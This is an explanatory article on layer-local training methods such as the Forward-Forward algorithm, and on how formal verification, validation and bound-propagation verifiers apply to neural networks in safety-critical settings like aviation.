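# Does training neural networks layer by layer make them easier to verify and validate?

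## What do verification, validation and layer-local training mean?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets from examples. Engineers use these networks for tasks where nobody can write the rule down directly, such as finding a runway in a camera image. Before a network goes into an aircraft or a car, someone has to show that it does what it should. That job has two parts, verification and validation, which engineers distinguish more strictly than people do in everyday speech.

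Nearly all networks in use learn by backpropagation, which computes one error at the network's output and sends it back through every layer. Layer-local training replaces that single error with a separate objective for each layer, and some researchers hope that the resulting networks will be easier to check. Ortiz Torres, Lange and Raulf (2025) of the German Aerospace Center trained a series of small image classifiers this way in *On Advancements of the Forward-Forward Algorithm*. Their four lightest networks have between 164,706 and 754,386 adjustable parameters and misclassify about 19 to 24 percent of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They report no verification results, but propose as their next step to investigate what such models offer for "complete verification and validation".

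### A chain of functions

A network with $L$ layers is a chain. The input $x$ goes into the first function, the result goes into the second, and so on to the output:

$$f(x) = f_L(\dots f_2(f_1(x)))$$

Each layer computes weighted sums of its inputs, adds a constant to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the results. A common choice is the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. The layer's outputs are called its activations. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

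Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, use an example small enough to work by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers and two output scores. With each ReLU written as the larger of zero and its input, the layers compute:

$$z_1 = \max(0,\; x_1 + x_2), \qquad z_2 = \max(0,\; x_1 - x_2)$$
$$z_3 = \max(0,\; z_1 + 3z_2), \qquad z_4 = \max(0,\; 2z_2 - z_1)$$
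$$y_1 = z_3, \quad y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$$

For the input $(1, 0)$, the first hidden layer outputs 1 and 1, and the second outputs 4 and 1. The scores are 4 and −9, so the network predicts the first class.

### One error for the whole network, or one for each layer

Training by backpropagation starts from the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the right answers. To reduce it, the procedure needs the gradient: how much the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Spyra (2025), in *Beyond Backpropagation*, writes the calculation as a recursion. Let $s_l$ be the sums in layer $l$ before the nonlinear function, and $\delta_l$ the sensitivity of the loss to those sums. Then

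$$\delta_l = (W_{l+1}^{T}\,\delta_{l+1}) \odot \sigma'(s_l)$$

where $W_{l+1}$ holds the weights of the next layer, $\odot$ multiplies element by element and $\sigma'$ is the slope of the nonlinear function. Multiplying $\delta_l$ by the activations that came in from the layer below gives the gradient for layer $l$'s own weights. Since $\delta_{l+1}$ contains $W_{l+2}$, and so on up to the output, every layer's update depends on all the layers after it. In the small network above, the correction to a weight feeding $z_1$ involves the factors 1 and −1 with which $z_1$ enters the second hidden layer, and then the factors 1, −2 and −1 in the output scores. There is a practical cost too, which Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2016), in *Decoupled Neural Interfaces using Synthetic Gradients*, spell out: a layer has to wait for its update until the rest of the network has run forward, produced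 the loss and passed the gradient back through every later layer in reverse order.

In layer-local training, each layer or small block of layers has its own training objective, and no gradients pass between blocks. One much-studied example is Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 Forward-Forward algorithm, which trains each layer to give high scores to correctly labelled inputs and low scores to wrongly labelled ones.

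Some methods let layers update early but are not layer-local under this definition. Jaderberg and colleagues, for example, attach small models that predict a layer's gradient before it arrives. Those models are trained to match the gradient from the later layers, so the layer's updates still depend on the output error.

Layer-local training also leaves the forward pass unchanged, so each layer still takes its input from the one before. Layers with separate objectives therefore still depend on one another. *The Price of Locality* (Wu, Liu and Chen, 2026) shows that when all the layers of a Forward-Forward network learn at once, every update to one layer shifts the inputs of the next. The paper's mathematical bound on the resulting error does not shrink to zero with more training. Such a bound could be an artefact of the analysis, but the experiments show the same pattern, a fast improvement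 followed by a plateau. The finished network is also the same chain $f_L(\dots f_1(x))$ as one trained end to end, so a change at the first layer can alter the output of every later layer.

### Verification and validation

In its systems engineering guidance, NASA defines verification as proof that a product complies with its requirements, which are written as "shall" statements. "Proof" here means engineering evidence in general, not only mathematical proof. Validation shows that the product accomplishes its intended purpose in its intended environment. NASA also describes verification as checking whether the product "was realized right", and validation as checking whether it was the right product.

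Suppose a team builds an image classifier to report whether a runway is in view as an aircraft approaches. The written requirement is that the classifier must be correct on at least 99.9 percent of daylight images taken within three kilometres of the listed airports. The team collects such images and finds that the classifier is correct on 99.95 percent of them, so verification succeeds. But the requirement doesn't mention fog, and the test images contain none. On the first foggy morning the classifier misses the runway, so it is unfit for its job even though it meets the requirement.

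The mistake is in the requirement. In *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023) use a vision-based landing system as an example and would have the applicant begin with an exhaustive list of the conditions in which the model will operate, including weather, and their expected proportions. If fog is missing from that list, checking the classifier against the list will not reveal the omission. This is one reason to validate requirements as well as products, as NASA requires its software project managers to do. The choice of training method has little bearing on this problem, because a team that trained the same classifier layer by layer and checked it against the same requirement would have the same gap.

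### Testing and proof

Verification in NASA's sense can be done by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Formal verification is more demanding because it requires a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a stated set. A test covers only the inputs somebody tried, which for images are a tiny fraction of those possible. There are $256^{784}$ possible 28 by 28 pixel images with 256 shades of grey, a number with 1,889 digits. Accuracy and the other usual scores for a learned model are test results, and Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues stress in *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* that these scores guarantee nothing about untested inputs.

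The small network from before shows the difference. We can prove that its first score is never lower than its second. ReLU outputs are never negative, so $y_1 = z_3$ is at least zero and $y_2 = -2z_3 - z_4$ is at most zero for every possible input. A thousand tests would have checked this for only a thousand inputs. The stronger claim that the first score is always strictly higher is false, because the input $(-1, 0)$ switches every ReLU off and makes both scores zero. One counterexample refutes a claim about all inputs, so tests can disprove such claims, but they cannot prove them without trying every input.

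This mattered in aviation. Certified avionics hardware has little storage, so engineers have proposed using neural networks to compress the data behind collision-avoidance systems. Simulated encounters can show that such a network usually behaves well, but *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) argues that they cannot show it always will, because any set of simulations is finite. The paper instead uses verification tools to bound the network's outputs, then works out every way an encounter could unfold under those outputs, given limits on how the aircraft can move. For systems modelled on ACAS X, a family of airborne collision-avoidance systems, this method proved that networks advising either horizontal or vertical manoeuvres were safe under the assumed limits. With looser limits on aircraft motion, it found potentially unsafe encounters,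 so the guarantee holds only under the original assumptions.

Testing is still needed because some requirements limit how often a failure may occur. In an illustrative hazard table, Durand and colleagues allow a runway detector to miss the runway once in 10,000 approaches. A proof that the detector behaves well on inputs near certain images does not give its miss rate, which has to be estimated from a sample that resembles real approaches.

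### What a verifier proves

A proof needs a specification, a precise statement of the property. For networks it usually has two parts: a precondition that picks out a set of inputs, and a postcondition that the outputs must satisfy for all of them. Local robustness is the specification that researchers have studied most. It holds at an example $x$, for a distance $\varepsilon$, if the predicted class stays the same everywhere within that distance:

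$$\text{for all } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon: \quad \arg\max_i f_i(x') = \arg\max_i f_i(x)$$

Here $f_i$ is the score of class $i$, and $\arg\max$ picks the class with the highest score. The distance is often the largest change to any single number in the input, so for an image, $\varepsilon$ limits how much each pixel can brighten or darken. Kwiatkowska and Zhang put the true class on the right-hand side, which also requires the network to classify $x$ correctly. An adversarial example is an input within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$ that the network assigns to a different class.

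In the small network, the input $(1, 0)$ is locally robust at every distance below 1. Any input closer than that has a positive $x_1$, so at least one of $z_1$ and $z_2$ is positive. This makes $z_3$ positive, which puts $y_1$ above zero and $y_2$ below zero. The origin is at distance exactly 1, and the scores tie there.

A classifier that gives every input the same class is locally robust everywhere, so robustness means little unless the classifier is also accurate. Local robustness also covers only changes within the distance $\varepsilon$. Durand and colleagues observe that most verification methods deal with pixel noise, which can represent sensor error but not changes such as brightness or scale. Fog alters a whole image at once, so a small $\varepsilon$ will generally exclude it.

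A verifier is the program that attempts the proof. It is sound if it never claims to have proved a false property, and complete if, given enough time, it always proves or refutes the property. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound but useless. Useful verifiers balance soundness and completeness against the computation required. According to Dolcetti and colleagues, complete methods give conclusive answers but scale poorly to large systems, while sound but incomplete methods scale better and raise false alarms.

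A false alarm occurs when a property holds but the verifier can't prove it. A network can therefore be robust but hard to verify, so "easier to verify" doesn't mean "more robust". One network is easier to verify than another if the same verifier, given the same specification, proves more properties of it, or proves the same properties in less time.

### Why learned weights strain ordinary assurance

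Engineers checked safety-critical software long before neural networks, and much of their method relies on traceability. Under DO-178C, the guidance for airborne software, they must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the test cases for that code and the test results. They must also trace the code back to the requirements, to ensure that every piece of code has a requirement.

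Durand and colleagues explain that a trained network breaks this in several places. It may hold millions of parameters, with different subsets active for different inputs, so nobody can trace the effect of one parameter on the output. The parameter values come from data, whereas the programmer of a conventional flight controller derives them from physics or the requirements. The intermediate layers build representations that engineers cannot read. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes in its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* how aircraft requirements usually lead to system requirements and then to component requirements, each justified by the one above. It concludes that for learned components "those links are broken". The lowest-level requirement would have to be the network itself, thousands of weights doing basic arithmetic. Testing is also harder, because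 current practice calls for repeatable, comprehensive tests over typical input ranges, and the FAA's *Certification Research Plan for AI Applications* notes that such ranges are hard to define when the inputs are very large or keep changing. There are no settled rules yet. EUROCAE's *WG 114* page lists the planned European standard for airborne machine learning as a draft, due on 31 December 2026.

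Layer-local training is attractive because it gives each layer a written objective, which loosely resembles the component requirements that ordinary assurance relies on. But a training objective is a quantity to improve on average over the examples, so a layer can do well on it and still fail badly on particular inputs. The objective also applies to the layer as a whole, so the weights inside remain as untraceable as before. Someone would still have to show that meeting every layer's objective is enough for the network to meet its requirement.

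### What local training could change

A verifier uses the finished weights and a specification, but not the training history. Layer-local training can therefore help with proof only by producing weights that allow tighter bounds, or by dividing the network into layers so that someone can prove properties of each one separately and combine the results. A fair comparison of training methods would hold the architecture, accuracy and verifier fixed. Size is an obvious confounder, since the German Aerospace Center's models are small and small networks are easier to verify whatever the training method.

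A separate question is whether testers can use a score at every layer to catch failures that don't show in the final output. Layer-local training could help testers in this way without making proofs easier, or vice versa.

The training method may make no difference to how much either kind of check could establish at best. In the runway example, the requirement omitted fog before anyone trained a network.

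## How is a network trained one layer at a time?

The Forward-Forward algorithm replaces backpropagation's forward and backward passes with two forward passes. One uses images paired with their correct labels (positive examples), and the other uses images paired with wrong labels (negative examples). Training aims to make each layer's score, called goodness, high for positive examples and low for negative ones.

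### Positive and negative examples

In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton tested the idea mainly on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. The images have a black border, so he overwrote the first ten pixels with a code for the label, one pixel per digit. A handwritten 7 with the code for 7 is a positive example, and the same 7 with the code for 3 is a negative one. Only the label differs, so a layer has to use image features that correlate with the label to tell the two apart.

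The wrong labels can be random, but training goes faster with wrong labels that the network currently rates as likely. Hinton found these by running each image through the network with a neutral label. Using them in the negative examples cut the number of epochs (passes through the training data) to about a third.

A layer's goodness is usually the sum of its squared activations, $g = \sum_j y_j^2$. The engineer sets a threshold $\theta$, and the layer should put positive examples well above it and negative examples well below. For one example of each kind, the loss is

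$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\theta - g_{\text{pos}}}\right) + \ln\left(1 + e^{g_{\text{neg}} - \theta}\right)$$

The left-hand term is close to zero when the positive example's goodness is far above the threshold, and grows roughly linearly with the shortfall when the goodness is far below it. The right-hand term does the reverse for the negative example.

### One update by hand

As an example, suppose a layer for a two-class problem has two ReLU units and three inputs: one image pixel and two label pixels. The image pixel is 1 and the first class is correct, so the positive example is $(1, 1, 0)$ and the negative example is $(1, 0, 1)$. Unit A starts with weights $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, unit B starts with $(1, 0, 1)$, and the threshold is 3.

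Both units output 1 on the positive example, so the goodness is $1^2 + 1^2 = 2$. They output 1 and 2 on the negative example, so the goodness is 5. The goodness should be higher on the positive example, but here it is lower. The loss is $\ln(1 + e^{1}) + \ln(1 + e^{2})$, about 3.44.

Now consider the weight from the second label pixel to unit B. That pixel is on only in the negative example, where the loss rises by 0.88 for each unit of goodness. Goodness in turn rises by twice the unit's output times the input, which is $2 \times 2 \times 1 = 4$. The gradient is therefore about 3.5, and with a step size of 0.1 the weight falls from 1 to 0.65. The weight from the first label pixel to unit B matters only in the positive example, and by the same arithmetic it rises from 0 to 0.15. Updating all six weights this way gives:

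| Example | Outputs before | Goodness before | Outputs after | Goodness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right label | 1, 1 | 2 | 1.12, 0.94 | 2.13 |
| Wrong label | 1, 2 | 5 | 0.79, 1.44 | 2.71 |

The loss has dropped to 1.78, but the wrong label still scores higher, so the layer needs more updates. The calculation did not use anything from later layers.

The algorithm divides each layer's outputs by their length, the square root of the goodness, before passing them to the next layer. Without this step, the next layer could separate positive from negative examples from the length of its input alone, without learning anything new. Before the update above, the outputs $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ have lengths 1.41 and 2.24. Dividing by these lengths gives $(0.71, 0.71)$ and $(0.45, 0.89)$, both of length 1, so the next layer can use only the relative sizes of the outputs.

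Engineers can finish training each layer before starting the next, or they can update every layer as each batch of examples passes through the network. *Prunability of Multi-Layer Perceptrons Trained with the Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) reports better results from the second method. With that method, however, each layer's inputs change during training because the layer before it is still being updated.

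### Reading out a class

A trained Forward-Forward network scores pairs of images and labels, so it needs an extra step to classify an image. Hinton describes two methods. The quick method runs the image once with a neutral label (ten entries of 0.1) and feeds the activations of all but the first hidden layer into an output layer trained to predict the class. The more accurate method runs the image once with each candidate label, which takes ten passes for ten classes, and picks the label with the highest total goodness across all but the first hidden layer.

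Hinton's Forward-Forward network with four hidden layers of 2,000 units each misclassified 1.36 percent of MNIST test images after 60 epochs. Backpropagation reaches about the same error in around 20 epochs. On the harder CIFAR-10 photographs, Forward-Forward networks had error rates of 41 to 46 percent, compared with 37 to 39 percent for backpropagation, according to *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026). These were small networks that did not use convolution, the reuse of the same weights across the whole image, which most image classifiers rely on.

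### Giving each layer its own classifier

An older approach uses a local objective other than goodness. It attaches a small classifier to each layer and trains the layer to help that classifier predict the correct class. Nøkland and Eidnes did this in 2019, and *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes similar work from 2018 onward. The attached classifiers, often called auxiliary heads, are usually discarded after training.

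Gong, Li and Abdulla (2025), in *Mono-Forward*, reached much the same design by simplifying Forward-Forward. Each layer $i$ gets a matrix $M_i$ with one column per class, and multiplying the layer's activations $a_i$ by it gives one score per class:

$$g_i = a_i^{T} M_i$$

The training loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that these scores assign to the right class. It is used to update the layer and its matrix. The layer's activations then go to the next layer, but gradients from that layer do not flow back. Training uses no negative examples, and classifying an image takes one pass.

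Gong and colleagues tested whether Forward-Forward's lower accuracy comes from training each layer separately or from the goodness objective. They trained a network with two hidden layers on CIFAR-10 in several ways. Ordinary Forward-Forward reached 48.6 percent accuracy. Keeping the goodness objective but letting the error flow back through the whole network raised this only to 50.1 percent. Comparing the right label with every wrong label at once, instead of with one, brought it to 53.3 percent, and standard backpropagation reached 58.4 percent. In this shallow network, most of the accuracy gap came from the objective. Mono-Forward's results fit that reading. It trains every layer separately, and on fully connected networks it came within a percentage point of backpropagation on CIFAR-10.

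### Blocks, and degrees of locality

A local objective can also cover several layers. In block-wise training, engineers divide the network into blocks, put an auxiliary head at the end of each, and use backpropagation only within each block. A block can be as small as one layer, which gives strict layer-by-layer training, or as large as the whole network, which gives ordinary end-to-end training.

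Feedback alignment and direct feedback alignment, two other well-known alternatives to backpropagation, are not layer-local in the sense used here. Feedback alignment sends the error back layer by layer, as backpropagation does, but replaces the next layer's weights $W_{l+1}^T$ in that calculation with a fixed random matrix. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to each layer through that layer's own random matrix. Jaiswal, Datta and Makin (2025) point out in *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* that both methods still have to carry errors from the output.

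| Method | What reaches a layer from later layers | When the layer can update |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | The output error, through the later layers' own weights | After a full forward and backward pass |
| Feedback alignment | The output error, layer by layer through random weights | After a full forward and backward pass |
| Direct feedback alignment | The output error, in one step through random weights | After a full forward pass |
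| Block-wise training | An error from the end of its own block | After its block has run |
| Layer-by-layer training | Nothing | As soon as it has run |

More feedback from the output does not guarantee a better network, and an accurate error from nearby seems to help more than a scrambled one from the output. Gong and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and measured 62.9 percent accuracy with feedback alignment and 57.5 percent with direct feedback alignment, compared with 85.0 percent with Mono-Forward and 86.2 percent with backpropagation.

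### What a layer can lose

The known weakness of local training is that a layer may drop information that later layers need. Suppose feature P predicts the class 80 percent of the time. Features Q and R each predict nothing alone, but whether they agree determines the class exactly. If the first layer has room for only two features and is judged by a simple classifier that adds up evidence, keeping P improves the classifier's predictions, while keeping Q and R does not. Training therefore favours P, and the first layer drops the information the second layer would need to work out whether Q and R agree. Backpropagation would have passed the second layer's errors back to the first, which would have favoured keeping both Q and R.

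Hinton acknowledged that later layers cannot influence what earlier layers learn, which he called an apparent major weakness. To address this, he proposed a recurrent network that processes the same image over several time steps and feeds each layer the previous step's activations from the layer above. It misclassified 1.31 percent of MNIST test images, but MNIST is too easy a benchmark to show whether this solves the problem.

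Larger networks show a pattern like the one in the example. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, cut a language model into four blocks, each with its own head for predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word). The later blocks barely improved on the first block's predictions. Each block had learned to make predictions itself and did little to prepare features for the next. Moon and colleagues say this is consistent with the idea of lost information but does not prove it. *LocalProp* (2026) reports a similar pattern in image networks, where early blocks separate the classes well but later ones stop improving, while networks trained with full backpropagation keep improving with depth.

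Wu and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions about the weights, that in a network trained with Forward-Forward, the activations for different inputs become more alike as depth increases. The layers' correction signals then all point in nearly the same direction, so extra layers add little. They also trained a 12-layer convolutional network, keeping the goodness objective and changing only the number of layers in each block. On CIFAR-10, accuracy rose from 53 percent with twelve one-layer blocks to 72 percent with three four-layer blocks and 79 percent with a single block. Standard backpropagation reached 86 percent.

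Here, locality accounted for a loss of about 26 percentage points and the goodness objective for about 7. In the two-layer network of Gong and colleagues, the losses were roughly 1.5 and 8. Depth is the most likely reason for the difference. A network with two hidden layers has only one point where a layer can produce output that the next layer can't use well, while a network with twelve has eleven such points in a row.

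### Two attempts at repair

Yang and colleagues analysed the problem for two layers trained at the same time. Let $\epsilon$ be the difference between two gradients for the first layer's weights: the one that the second layer's loss would give, and the one that the first layer's own loss does give. If $D_i$ is how far the second layer's loss is from its best possible value at step $i$, then under standard assumptions

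$$D_{i+1} \le (1 - \alpha\mu)\, D_i + \alpha \|\epsilon_i\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is half the first layer's learning rate and $\mu$ is a constant of the loss. The factor $(1 - \alpha\mu)$ shrinks the distance at every step, but the last term can add to it again. Backpropagation makes $\epsilon$ zero by construction. With local losses nothing keeps it small, so the bound no longer ensures that the final layer's loss goes down.

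Their remedy, successive gradient reconciliation, adds a penalty at each boundary between layers. One layer's output is the next layer's input, so both layers' losses have a gradient with respect to the same values. The penalty is the squared distance between those two gradients. The later layer changes its own weights to reduce the penalty, and no error travels backward. If the penalty reached zero at every boundary, the updates would be the same as under backpropagation.

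In practice, the gain is modest. The comparison used a ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcuts that carry activations past some of the layers, divided into four blocks. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty raised accuracy from 69.4 to 70.7 percent. The penalty changes only the later layer, so it can train that layer to use the features it receives but can't restore a feature that the earlier layer has dropped.

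*DeeperForward* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changes the goodness score instead. When goodness is based on squared activations, each weight's update is proportional to its unit's output. In the worked example, unit B's output of 2 made its corrections for the negative example twice as large as unit A's. A few strongly active units can therefore dominate the learning while others become inactive. DeeperForward uses the plain average of the activations as goodness. Between layers it subtracts that average and rescales the result, which removes the goodness, as dividing by the length did before. It also splits each layer's units into one group per class, so the group averages serve as class scores and one pass is enough to classify an input.

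With these changes, a 17-layer network reached 86.2 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The same network reached 79.4 percent with squared goodness and 81.2 percent without shortcuts between layers. Networks of 33 and 100 layers were not significantly more accurate.

### Accuracy against backpropagation in 2026

The results below are test accuracies in percent. The rows use different networks, so the useful comparison is within each row.

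| Source | Training | Network and data | Local | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gong and colleagues | Layer by layer | 4-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 85.0 | 86.2 |
| Sun and colleagues | Layer by layer | 17-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 86.2 | 94.0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 16 blocks | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 85.7 | 92.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 blocks | ResNet-32, CIFAR-10 | 92.9 | 92.8 |
| Yang and colleagues | 2 blocks | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 76.4 | 76.6 |
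| Yang and colleagues | 3 blocks | Small vision transformer, ImageNet | 78.7 | 79.4 |

The backpropagation figure beside DeeperForward comes from a network that also trained on altered copies of the images, which widens that gap somewhat. Since then, *Forward-Only Convolutional Neural Networks with Learnable Channel-Class Assignment* (2026) has reached 89.4 percent on CIFAR-10 with a 17-layer network. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it reached 63.5 percent, against 70.7 percent for backpropagation. Wu and colleagues tested many methods on networks of 18 to 56 layers. On CIFAR-10, backpropagation scored 95 to 96 percent, methods with local classifiers scored 5 to 8 points less, and methods based on goodness scored 31 to 42 percent.

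Strict layer-by-layer training falls further behind backpropagation on larger images. Jiang, Al-Hashimi and Xu (2026), in *Covariance-Aware Goodness for Scalable Forward-Forward Learning*, argue that the usual score measures how strong each feature is but ignores which features occur together. Adding that information and scores for separate image regions raised accuracy from 64.9 to 71.6 percent on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Their best strictly layer-by-layer network reached 73.0 percent, one with four-layer blocks reached 84.0 percent, and backpropagation reached 87.6 percent. They did not test on the full 1,000-class ImageNet, for which *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* lists a Forward-Forward variant that reached 25.7 percent when trained from scratch.

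Local training sometimes does better than backpropagation. Yang and colleagues trained networks without shortcuts at increasing depth on CIFAR-10. With backpropagation, accuracy fell to 37.7 percent at 47 layers and training failed altogether at 57, while their local method stayed at about 85 percent. In very deep networks, the error signal can vanish or explode as it passes backward through the layers, and local training avoids this. But shortcuts are the standard fix, so the advantage matters little for modern designs.

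*NoProp* (2025) drops even the forward pass during training. Each block receives the image and a noisy version of the label, and learns to remove the noise. The blocks don't need one another's outputs until training is over, so updating one block can't change another's inputs. The method has been less accurate so far. Jiang and colleagues list it at 46.1 percent on CIFAR-100, against 70.8 percent for their own method. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) applies a related denoising objective to text and comes within about 0.04 of an end-to-end model's loss.

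### Language models

Most language models are transformers, networks that predict the next token from the ones before it. Nobody had trained a large one from scratch with local objectives until 2026, when *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues) did so for models of 340 million to 2 billion parameters, each cut into two or four blocks. Normally each block's head learns its own weights for turning activations into scores for tens of thousands of possible tokens. In SOLO every head uses a read-only copy of the final block's version of these weights from the previous training step. No gradient crosses a block boundary, so the method counts as layer-local, but the early blocks receive some information from the end of the network through the copied weights.

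Language models are usually compared by perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the actual text. At 2 billion parameters, perplexity was 20.93 with backpropagation, 21.57 with SOLO using two blocks, and 22.21 with SOLO using four. SOLO's average accuracy on six standard tests was within one percentage point of backpropagation's. Moon and colleagues trained a 400-million-parameter model with separate heads, and their losses correspond to perplexity about 3 percent higher than backpropagation's with two blocks and 6 percent higher with four. SOLO's gaps at 2 billion parameters are almost the same size.

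Wu and colleagues found that local classifiers fell further behind backpropagation as models grew, with perplexity 20 percent worse at 7 million parameters and 51 percent worse at 124 million. But their larger models also had more layers, from 2 up to 12, and therefore more boundaries between separately trained parts where local training could go wrong. Yin and colleagues kept the number of blocks fixed and found that the gap narrowed as models grew. The apparent contradiction would be explained if the gap depends mainly on the number of boundaries, but confirming this would take an experiment that varies model size and number of blocks separately.

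Local training can also adapt an existing model. *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026) cuts a pretrained transformer at its midpoint. The upper half learns the new task, and the lower half learns to reconstruct its own features.

The locally trained networks that come closest to matching backpropagation have only two to four large blocks, which limits how far they can be checked piece by piece. SOLO's two-block model has 24 layers but only one internal boundary, and the layers within each block are still trained together.

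### Why people train this way

The most common reason to train this way is to save memory. Backpropagation has to store each layer's activations until the error has propagated back to that layer, whereas a local method can discard them as soon as the block has updated. Moon and colleagues found that training in four blocks reduced activation memory by a factor of up to 2.2. But the auxiliary heads added 39 to 48 percent to the training computation for the more accurate versions of the 400-million-parameter model.

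A related motive is that different machines can train different blocks at once if the blocks don't have to wait for one another. Training this way, Yin and colleagues processed up to 1.44 times as much text per second as the best backpropagation run with the same division into stages.

Forward-Forward does not always deliver these savings. *Energy-Efficient Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2025) reports that, on real hardware, it took 4.1 to 7.4 times as long as backpropagation and used 4.1 to 6.3 times as much energy, with about the same memory. Hinton had not promised savings on ordinary computers, and he expected large models to keep using backpropagation. He thought his algorithm could be useful as a model of learning in the brain and for training networks on low-power analog hardware. The exact function a layer computes on such hardware may be unknown, in which case Forward-Forward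 can still train the network but backpropagation cannot.

The biological motive is the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends error derivatives backward. Forward-Forward, however, learns from deliberately mislabelled examples, and Gong and colleagues note that there is also little evidence that brains generate these.

Ease of verification is a later addition to this list. The German Aerospace Center study raised it in 2025 as future work, and Hinton did not propose the algorithm for that purpose. None of the losses described here rewards weights that a verifier can bound tightly, so if locally trained networks turn out to be easier to verify, that will be a side effect.

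## How does a verifier prove something about a network, and how far does it scale?

A verifier proves a statement about infinitely many inputs by computing limits on what the network can output. A network with one input and two hidden units is enough to show the main techniques. Its input $x$ lies between −1 and 1, and it computes

$$a = \max(0,\; x), \qquad b = \max(0,\; -x), \qquad y = a + b$$

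The output is the absolute value of $x$, so it never exceeds 1. The property to prove is that the output is at most 1.5.

### Passing bounds through the layers

The method that takes the least computation, called interval bounds, tracks a lowest and a highest value for every unit. Since $x$ lies between −1 and 1, $a$ and $b$ each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. That range is too wide to prove a limit of 1.5, so the verifier reports a possible violation that can't occur. For the output to reach 2, $a$ and $b$ would both have to be 1, but $a$ is 1 only at $x = 1$ and $b$ only at $x = -1$. This information is lost because interval bounds are calculated as if each unit varied independently.

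Linear bounds keep it. Between −1 and 1, the graph of $\max(0, x)$ never rises above the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$. The same is true of $b$ with the line reversed, so

$$a \le \frac{x + 1}{2}, \qquad b \le \frac{1 - x}{2}, \qquad a + b \le 1$$

When the two bounds are added, $x$ cancels. The result is 1, which proves the property and is also the true maximum.

Both methods are forms of bound propagation, which computes limits for each layer from the limits for the layer before. They also use a relaxation, which replaces the exact set of values a unit can take with a larger set that is easier to handle. The methods are sound because whatever holds for the larger set also holds for the network. But the larger set includes values the network can never produce, and these cause the false alarms.

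A ReLU needs relaxing only if the verifier can't tell whether it is on or off. Suppose the weighted sum $z$ going into it lies between $l$ and $u$. If $l$ is at least zero, the unit outputs $z$, and if $u$ is at most zero, it outputs 0. Either way the unit is exactly linear over the whole range. If $l$ is negative and $u$ positive, the unit is unstable, and the verifier has to settle for

$$\lambda z \;\le\; \max(0, z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

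Any slope $\lambda$ in that range gives a valid lower line, but some give much tighter bounds than others. In the example, using the same slope for both units makes the two lines cancel, which gives an exact lower bound of 0 on the output. With slope 1 for $a$ and slope 0 for $b$, the lower bound is $x$, which can be as low as −1. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes how the winning verifier, α,β-CROWN, chooses such bounds by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to tighten the final result.

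In a deeper network, the verifier works backward from the output. It writes the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's units, then replaces each unit with its upper line if its weight is positive and its lower line if its weight is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, and the verifier repeats this step until only the inputs are left. The result is a linear function of the inputs, and its maximum over the input range is easy to compute.

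The lines for each unit depend on its $l$ and $u$, which come from the earlier layers, so loose bounds in early layers make the relaxation looser in later ones. Suppose the example had another layer with one unit, $\max(0,\; y - 1.5)$. Linear bounds put $y$ between 0 and 1, which proves that the unit is always off. Interval bounds put $y$ between 0 and 2, so the bounds on $y - 1.5$ are −1.5 and 0.5, and the verifier must relax the unit as unstable even though its output is always 0.

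Other verifiers keep track of shared inputs by using different shapes. A zonotope writes each value as a centre plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. In the example, with unknowns $e_1$ and $e_2$ for the error in each ReLU, it gives

$$a = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e_1, \qquad b = 0.25 - 0.5x + 0.25e_2$$

The terms in $x$ cancel again, so the sum lies between 0 and 1. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, and PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, use zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which can represent a layer's possible outputs exactly but require more computation.

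### Splitting into cases

A verifier can also prove that $y$ is at most 1 in this example without relaxing anything, by splitting the inputs into two cases. If $x$ is at least zero, then $b$ is 0 and $y = x$, which is at most 1. If $x$ is at most zero, then $a$ is 0 and $y = -x$, which is also at most 1.

Branch and bound automates this. The verifier bounds the whole problem, and if the bound is too loose, it splits the problem in two and bounds each half. It drops every part it has proved and keeps splitting the others until none are left or it finds a counterexample. It can split the range of an input, or it can split on whether an unstable ReLU is on or off. The two kinds of split are equivalent in the example, but not in larger networks. Splitting input ranges works well for a controller with five inputs. A small colour photograph has 3,072 inputs, and halving each range once would give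 $2^{3072}$ parts, so verifiers for images usually split on ReLUs. PyRAT uses input splits for small problems and ReLU splits for larger networks.

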